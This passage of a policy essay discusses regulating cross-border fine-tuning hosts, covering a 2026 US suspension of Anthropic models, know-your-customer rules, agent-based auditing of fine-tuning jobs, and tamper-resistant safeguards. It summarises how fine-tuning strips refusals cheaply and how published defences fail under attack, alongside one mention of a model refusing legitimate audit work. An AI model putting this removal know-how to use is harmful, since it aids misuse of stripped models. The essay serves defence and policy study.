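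The letter did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass.

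According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic explained that blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible at short notice. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order depended on nationality, so sorting users by address would have misclassified an American in Paris or a French citizen in Boston. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them.

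On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes a further letter, dated 30 June, that ended the requirement for both models. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

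The episode is a good reason to doubt that online services escape national law. One letter stopped a service for customers in every country, because it came from the government with authority over the company that ran the service. If Germany had wanted the models switched off worldwide, it would have had to persuade Anthropic or the US government, and a host in Singapore with no American business could have ignored the same letter.

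A fine-tuning host that had to refuse customers of certain nationalities would face a milder version of Anthropic's problem. Anthropic said its model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who expect an answer in seconds. A host has far fewer customers and can delay a training job for a day while it checks a passport or company register. Vetting is therefore more realistic for fine-tuning than for chatbots, provided the law gives hosts time to prepare.

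The shutdown also helped foreign competitors market their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a permissive licence, and promised customers access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard such announcements as responses to the order. A model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to build, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and marketing of the release. Z.ai's promise had some substance, though, because no government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

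### Is access to a hosted model an export?

In its letter, the Commerce Department assumed that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it over the internet. No court has ruled on that assumption in this case. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, said in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit ended after access returned.

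The order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that the department regularly sends to tell exporters they now need a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern sales of semiconductors or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented. One of the regulations it cited was also an odd match, because it concerns military intelligence in only certain countries, including China and Russia.

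American export rules cover goods, software and technology, and they treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a French colleague, that counts as an export to France. But the disclosure must involve a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model is not a release, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

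The department's past statements support this argument. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules, said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website when it sent the letter.

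Members of Congress also seem to have thought that the bureau lacked this power, since the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to grant it. The House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate's version may not settle every case, since according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow.

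The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce most of a model's abilities by training on its answers, then selling access slowly gives the model away. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing that version a release, it is hard to see why it should make selling access to a model one.

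The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item. This makes sense for an answer that explains how to build part of a missile, but it does not support an order that covered whole models regardless of what users asked.

The sceptics have the stronger case on ordinary use, but fine-tuning raises different questions. A host that lets a foreign customer download altered weights hands over the model itself, and the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. However, the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. An open-weight model would seem to qualify, at least until the host changes it. With a closed model, the customer never receives the weights, so the dispute about access applies in full.

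Export controls restrict what a country's companies send abroad, whereas the argument about borders concerns customers who buy services from abroad. American export law might stop an American host from serving a customer in Germany, but German export law would not stop that customer from buying the same service from a host in Singapore.

### What one country can do alone

The simplest measure is a fine, which works if the host has something to lose in the country. Google and Amazon have plenty to lose in the EU, so Premise 3 is plainly false for them. A host with no assets there can ignore the fine, because courts generally do not collect another state's fines. Private victims may do better if they win damages, since many courts will enforce a foreign judgment for damages. Yew and colleagues cite lawyers in Italy and South Korea who had similarly little leverage when they wanted websites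 hosted in the United States to take down their citizens' content.

A country can also block the service. Under Article 20 of China's Interim Measures, if a generative AI service from abroad does not meet Chinese requirements, the internet regulator notifies the relevant authorities, which take technical measures against it. Blocking suits fine-tuning much less well than it suits a chatbot that millions of people want to use every day, where it is a reasonable approach. A fine-tuning customer needs to reach the host only to upload the data, start the job and collect the weights, and could do all of that by disguising their connection for an afternoon. A block would mainly discourage ordinary businesses, which have less reason to go to the trouble.

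Pressure on a host's suppliers can work where a fine or a block would not, and the United States has tried it with chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around its limits on chip sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule addresses the same cross-border problem that foreign fine-tuning services raise, but for chips rather than safety training.

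Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Sellers with pending or ongoing deals have 90 days to get the new licences.

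The rule does not affect the fraudster in the invented case, who is German and has no interest in training an advanced model. But it lets the United States set conditions on computers in Malaysia without sending officials there. A similar rule could require data centres that buy advanced chips to rent them only to hosts that vet their customers. Few governments could impose such a rule, because few have companies whose chips the rest of the world needs. The rule would also do nothing about small models, which people can train on less advanced hardware.

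Even the United States needed a foreign government's help to inspect a company abroad. The Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of violating export controls. Tang reports that American agents carried out on-site checks of the company together with Singapore's law enforcement. Singapore has since confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers. Malaysia, which is also investigating, says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. Without those governments' agreement, the United States could not have inspected chips already in place, though it could still have cut off the supply of new ones.

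### Making domestic hosts responsible

Governments can also regulate the hosts and businesses they can already reach. The U.S. debate over Chinese open-weight models has produced several such proposals. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies continue hosting Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. No careful company would guarantee the security of any large model, wherever it came from, so the order would have worked much like a ban.

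The administration also considered using the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods and technology. Listing a developer restricts what Americans can supply to it, but does not by itself stop them from using what it gives away. Google's distillation service uses a Z.ai model as the teacher, even though Z.ai is already on the list.

Interest in banning Chinese AI models revived in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* noted the practical obstacle that companies can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Within days, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described an administration that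 seemed to want to preserve open models while taking a hard line on China.

By November officials were discussing a much milder plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews.com. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The disclosures were meant to discourage the practice through publicity, without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

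Disclosure is difficult once somebody has fine-tuned the model. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. An American business that buys a finished model from a foreign host may not know what the base model was. The report also puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. That is far more than the 20 cents it took with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a small company or a criminal gang could still afford it.

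These proposals mostly concern espionage, security flaws and dependence on China, not the loss of refusals, but strict liability for domestic hosts could create the trade that the argument about borders predicts. If American hosts stopped offering Chinese models because the liability was too great, a firm in Ohio could order the fine-tuning in Singapore, download the weights and run the model at home. The law would have moved the work abroad, along with records that American investigators might have wanted.

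A rule that applies when a business uses or sells a model in the country avoids this weakness. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for making market access depend on safety tests for all models, including American ones. The firm in Ohio would gain nothing by going to Singapore if the rule also covered models changed after the developer's test. The firm would have to test the altered model or be held responsible for using it untested. The fraudster in Germany would skip the test, and a regulator would have to find the model before enforcing the rule.

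## What a host can detect and refuse

In the invented fraud, the host in Singapore had the sample letters and the altered model on its machines before any regulator could have known the model existed. If the host had looked at them, it could have refused the job. Screening means a host's checks on its customers, their training data, the resulting model and its use. How much a host can learn from a check depends heavily on when it makes the check.

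### From sign-up to download

Before training starts, the host can check the customer's identity. A passport or company registration links the job to somebody the police can find, and the host can check the name against sanctions lists. But identity is poor evidence of intent, since a first-time fraudster has a genuine passport and a clean record.

Next, the host can examine the training data. A simple filter should catch uploads that pair criminal requests with helpful answers. But filtering examples one by one is not enough, because a dataset can change a model in ways that no single example reveals.

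After training, the host can test the model and compare it with the base model. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of whether fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, and it also reveals damage the customer did not intend. It cannot show why the customer wanted the change. A model that answers questions about breaking into computers might belong to a criminal or to a company that tests its clients' security.

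Finally, the host can monitor how the customer uses the model. Real requests are the best evidence of intent, but the harm may have begun by the time the host sees them.

The host loses this last check when the customer downloads the weights. It still has a record of the customer's identity and the test results, which might help an investigation, but it can no longer correct a wrong approval.

### What one host's terms cover

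Thinking Machines made Tinker generally available on 12 December 2025. The company added Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the same day (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A host's checks matter most for models like this, which few customers could train themselves.

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate account details and not hide their identity. Customers also confirm that they are not in an embargoed country or on American or similar sanctions lists, and that no listed party controls them or owns half or more of them. The company has "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do and upload, by automated or manual review. It can immediately suspend anyone whose use may be fraudulent or poses a security risk.

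The terms give the company these powers but do not describe how it uses them. A host has a fair reason to keep its methods private, because a published list of checks would help people get past them. But a government that wanted to rely on screening would need a legal duty on the host to screen, or an inspector who could see what the host does in practice, because the contract only reserves the host's right to screen.

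Thinking Machines has a further contract for its own models, the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which binds anyone who downloads or modifies the weights. It forbids removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but no way to detect the violation. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard once a model's weights are open.

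### Know-your-customer rules

In January 2024, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The requirement would extend to these companies' foreign resellers, so a customer could not avoid the check by buying through an intermediary.

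The proposal has a gap for fine-tuning. A company that rented servers to a foreign host would have to identify the host. It is less clear whether the host would have to identify its own customers, because it sells training jobs and may not count as an infrastructure provider. The proposal would also do more for other countries than for the United States. It would cover a German who used an American cloud company, but not an American who used an independent host in Singapore.

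*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American machines but argued that the proposed measures would not achieve it. The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

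The American rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, does not fill the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence if a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered, in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The count covers all such companies at one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a host with many Chinese customers might contribute to it. A German customer who needs eight accelerators for an afternoon would not count towards the threshold, and the requirement does not depend on what anyone is training. The rule is interim, and the Bureau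 of Industry and Security is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

A third measure would rely on voluntary reports from cloud companies. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Hosts' contracts with their customers can be an obstacle to such reporting. Thinking Machines, for example, promises to keep customers' confidential datasets secret unless the law requires disclosure, and even then it must warn the customer first if the law permits. A host that volunteered a suspicious dataset to the government could therefore be breaking its own contract. The bill would help if it protected hosts that volunteered such data.

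None of these measures currently imposes a general duty on American fine-tuning hosts to identify their customers. Such a duty would probably deter some people, but it would be less effective against front companies and stolen accounts, and customers whom one host turns away can try others.

### An AI agent as auditor

Reading every dataset and testing every model by hand would take a large staff. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried giving the work to an AI agent, a model that can use software tools over many steps. Schulman works at Thinking Machines and Carlini at Anthropic, but the study does not show that either company audits its customers' jobs this way.

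The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. It had access to the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model. Depending on the experiment, it could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models, or write short programs. It could also run a standard safety test, consisting of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, and adapt the test to what it found in the data. After each audit, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

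The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful and built from attacks that others had already published. The five harmless ones used two general collections of questions and answers, a dataset on proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits.

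A host using such scores would have to choose a threshold for flagging a job. A lower threshold would catch more harmful jobs but also flag more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags. The table gives the share of audits of harmful jobs that ended in a flag, at three false positive rates.

| What the agent could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
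|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all the main tools together | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

A standard safety test alone missed four in five harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The agent did much better when it could read the data before deciding what to test. With the full set of tools, it caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time, and it could often explain what the customer was trying to do.

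More tools did not help at every threshold. With the full set, the share of harmful jobs caught fell from 56.2% to 6.2% when the researchers lowered the allowed false positive rate from 1% to zero. They ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so 1% is one audit, and a single high score for a harmless job accounts for the whole drop.

Egler and colleagues also had ten agents audit the same job separately, then had another agent read their reports and investigate further. Using only the training data and both models' answers to questions, the agents together caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. This may be the study's most useful result for a host, because false positives are the larger problem.

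### How far to trust the figures

The researchers chose harmful jobs that could pass ordinary filters, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the datasets. A host's real customers would include some who upload openly harmful data, and a simple filter would stop many of them. The 56.2% therefore applies to capable attackers, and a host should be able to catch a larger share of all harmful jobs. However, these attackers had not designed their data to fool this particular agent. The researchers tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

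The false positive rate is less well supported. Even if the hundred audits were independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 5%, and they are not independent, because they are repeated audits of five models. Twenty audits of the protein model provide a lot of evidence about that model but very little about the next customer's. Five datasets cannot represent everything that a busy host receives.

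Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a newer one might do better, though a stronger model is not automatically a better auditor. The researchers used Sonnet partly because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's more capable model at the time, made it refuse to engage with material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A host may need special permission from a developer to use the best models for this work.

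### One flag in nineteen

Suppose that a host receives 10,000 jobs and that ten of them are harmful. Nobody has published the real proportion, but most people who pay for fine-tuning presumably want a better chatbot or a tidier report. With the full set of tools and a 1% false positive rate, the host would catch 10 × 0.562 = 5.6 of the harmful jobs. It would also flag 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is then

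5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5.3%

or about one in 19. The host misses four harmful jobs and has about a hundred innocent customers under suspicion.

This happens because harmless jobs are far more common than harmful ones. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The last row below is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that an auditor can reach a rate of 0.1% on a real host's jobs.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | False positive rate | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
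|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 6 | about 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 10 | 5% | about 6 | about 500 | 1 in 84 |
| 100 | 1% | about 56 | about 99 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 6 | about 10 | 1 in 3 |

Only one flagged job in 19 would be harmful, so a host could not fairly refuse every flagged job, let alone report every flagged customer to the police. Someone would have to review the flags. At an hour per flag, reviewing the flagged jobs among the 10,000 would take about 106 hours, or 19 hours for each harmful job found. A large cloud company could easily staff this, but a host with a dozen employees might not be able to, and an hour is optimistic if the data are in Kashmiri or concern proteins.

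The automated part is cheaper. An audit with two of the tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The full set of tools costs more, and auditing each job ten times would cost at least $10. But even the basic audit would have cost at least five times as much as the 20-cent job that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A host that exempted small jobs would let jobs like that one through, so it would probably have to add a fixed fee to every order.

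### The customers who look suspicious

False alarms affect some customers more than others. In the study, the job on proteins and disease received high risk scores because the agent treated the data as false medical information. The teaching examples of insecure code also looked dangerous, with some reason, since a criminal could use them. Simpler filters also raise false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in a public dataset of ordinary helpful answers. One of the flagged texts in the study was a harmless reflection on death.

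The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor very coherent. Egler and colleagues count a flag on this model as a false positive because the customer in their scenario meant no harm. But the model's safety training had been accidentally weakened, so the flag would have identified a real problem. A host may help such a customer by reporting the flag as a fault in the model, but will annoy them by treating it as an accusation.

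Screening is hardest on security and safety researchers, because their fine-tuning jobs can be identical to an attacker's. Before Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling models, it tested what an attacker could get from them by training versions to comply with harmful requests. A perfect screen for harmful training would have flagged that job. Thinking Machines also points out that the winners of a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. To encourage more work of this kind, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models.

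Identity checks are more useful for clearing legitimate customers than for catching criminals. A hospital or university laboratory could register a project in advance, giving the host's reviewers a plausible explanation for data that would otherwise look alarming. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted defenders fine-tuning access before a model's weights become public. But vetting favours established institutions. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them would wait longer or give up, and might download a model instead, leaving the host with nothing to check. At the least, a host that refuses a job should give a reason and let the customer appeal to a person.

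### Repairing the model instead

A host can avoid much of this guesswork by restoring refusals in every model it trains, whatever the customer intended. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example can be enough. After the customer's training had finished, they trained the model again on one harmful request answered with a refusal. An algorithm chose this example from 256 candidates, and the model went through it ten times.

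They tried this on three open-weight models that they had first trained on a hundred harmful examples:

| Model | Harmful answers at the start | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked completely only for Llama. The other two models ended slightly safer than they began, but Mistral began with poor safety and still answered one in six harmful requests after the repair. How much safety a host can restore depends on the base model's original safety training.

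The repair barely reduces a model's usefulness to customers. Llama, fine-tuned on a harmless school mathematics dataset, solved 84.9% of the test problems both before and after the repair. Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, using the service's minimum of ten examples. Training on database queries had raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to zero. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 86.40% to 86.38%.

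Their explanation is that the weight change that restores refusals is almost directly opposite to the one made by harmful training, and that only a few independent directions matter. A small change in the opposite direction can therefore undo much of the harmful training's effect. This fits the evidence from Guo and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data does not remove a model's knowledge of what is harmful.

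Repair has a large practical advantage over detection. The host needs no threshold because the clinic and the fraudster get the same treatment, and the extra training takes a minute or two for a small model. Repairing a harmless model causes no problems except for researchers who need one without refusals. They would have to ask for it, but reviewing a few such requests is far easier than investigating a hundred flags to find six harmful jobs.

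A host should still test the model afterwards. Li and colleagues tested defences at one stage of fine-tuning against attacks at another, and found that a defence rarely worked outside its own stage. Most of the evidence for one-example repair comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Restoring refusals also solves only part of the problem, because the fraudster's model would still write excellent letters from a Californian bank, and might do so for anyone whose request sounded innocent.

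The repair is also as easy to undo as the original safety training was. If the host keeps the model, it can repeat the repair after every job and block further training in between. A customer who downloads the repaired weights can remove the refusals again, unless the model is too large for that customer to train.

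## Safeguards built to survive retraining

A host's repair to a model's safeguards lasts only until someone trains the model again, and a customer who has downloaded the weights can do that anywhere. Some researchers have therefore tried to build into the weights safeguards that survive even training intended to remove them. If this worked, a host's location and whether it checked its customers would matter much less.

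### What "tamper-resistant" means

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. A useful claim about a defence has to state how much harder it makes removal.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out what such a claim needs. A developer publishes a model with weights θ. An attacker with a limited budget changes them, and the result of attack a is a new set of weights, a(θ). One test, S, measures safety and another, C, measures ability. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if safety stays high after a broad range of strong attacks:

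S(a(θ)) ≥ s for every attack a that costs no more than B, while C(θ) ≥ c

The condition on ability is there because a developer could defeat every attack by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

Calling a safeguard "tamper-proof" does not specify which behaviour it protects, which attacks the developer tried, how much training those attacks used or how much ability the model lost. A regulator could check a more specific claim, for example that after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 harmful examples by any common method, the model still refuses 90% of harmful requests, and that it scores two points lower on a general exam than it would without the safeguard.

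Even the amount of training is easy to misread. Researchers often measure it in steps. In each step, the software updates the weights once using a batch of examples. Batches vary in size, so 500 steps could mean 4,000 examples or 32,000.

It is reasonable to expect a safeguard to withstand only a limited amount of retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards.

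### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues also built a defence, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which the developer rehearses the attack before publishing the model. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, software makes a copy and fine-tunes it on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have made it work less well. The adjustment also has to preserve the model's performance on ordinary text, so the training as a whole minimises

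λ₁ × (success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ability on ordinary text)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 rounds.

How the attack's success was measured made a large difference. When training rewarded large errors in the attacker's copy, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going slightly longer would have succeeded. Training worked better when it pushed the copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words, and it eventually held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

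The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing would score 25%. The last column shows scores on a general exam, excluding the related subjects.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | Earlier defence (RMU), average after attacks | General exam, original and with TAR |
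|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept most of its effect after the attacks, while the earlier defence lost nearly all of its own. But TAR also lowered scores on the general exam by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for users who had no interest in weapons.

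TAR did much less to protect refusals, the subject of Premise 1. After five kinds of attack, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the original. TAR's protection of knowledge was also less consistent against LoRA and similar low-compute methods than against full retraining, which is a problem because hosts commonly sell LoRA fine-tuning.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

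TAR is meant to block access to knowledge the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological weapons before training, to try to keep the model from learning that information.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that another model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The second stage passes the rest to a small AI classifier meant to separate sensitive biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

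The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

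A test-taker who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. To keep such shortcuts from inflating the models' scores, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never presents the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on separate tests of general knowledge and common sense.

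O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice with LoRA and twice by retraining all the weights. The models still contained much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. The researchers reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best methods developers apply after training, including circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal signals that harmful material sets off in a model. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but added no knowledge of weapons to the filtered models.

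An attack of 10,000 steps is still very small compared with building a model. It used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training, and took roughly 17 hours on two accelerators. If each accelerator rented for three dollars an hour, the attack would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run many more.

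These models were also built for research. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and none of the models could compete with commercial ones of the same size. Nobody knows whether a much larger model, which learns more from each document, would need a stricter filter.

Filtering also does not make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Filtering would not hinder the fraudster who wants fake letters from a Californian bank, because a model that has read any business correspondence can write them.

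### Claims and outside tests

Papers that propose a defence usually report better results than other researchers find when they attack the defence. According to Casper and colleagues, their authors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by others, the best defences have held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of this gap may arise because Casper and colleagues count examples on one side of the comparison and steps on the other. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. The rest of the gap is probably real, because people who build a defence test it against the attacks they thought of, while an attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack.

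TamperBench, a common test that Hossain and colleagues built, gives the clearest evidence. They tested five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the weights that each defence's developers had released. One used TAR, two used forms of circuit breaking, and two were trained against simulated attacks on the model's internal state. The undefended model's worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.88 out of 1.

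TAR had the best result, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, compared with about 45% for the original model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. CRL, a form of circuit breaking, preserved the model's ability and reduced the average damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made almost no difference against malicious fine-tuning, where the worst score was 0.87.

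Hossain and colleagues also re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and attackers could still make these models comply. Four other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. The seventh, TAR, reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

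Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried one with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster to this attack, the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But against a full-strength LoRA attack, every version they tried still ended with a score of 0.82 or higher.

A defence that fails against an unrestricted attacker may still be useful to a host, which can limit the number of training steps and filter out most of the harmful examples. Booster might cope with the examples that get through. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits. These defences therefore work best with the host's cooperation, although building safeguards into the weights was supposed to make that cooperation unnecessary.

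New defences continue to appear, some with very little evidence. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Booster with another method on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The highest refusal rate after the attack was 50%, from a version that used only the Booster component. As they acknowledge, they tested each version in a single run on ten prompts. Five refusals out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

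TamperBench did not cover models with filtered training data, so the 10,000-step figure for *Deep Ignorance* rests on attacks that its own developers ran. O'Brien and Casper, who led that study, are also listed first and second on the review that warns against relying on such figures. They acknowledge that different attacks would probably extract more from their models. Until outside researchers have tested the models, the result is promising but no better established than the earlier claims were when they first appeared.

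Developers of the most capable open-weight models rarely publish the results of hostile fine-tuning tests. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from these tests before release. Thinking Machines has since run similar tests on Inkling.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

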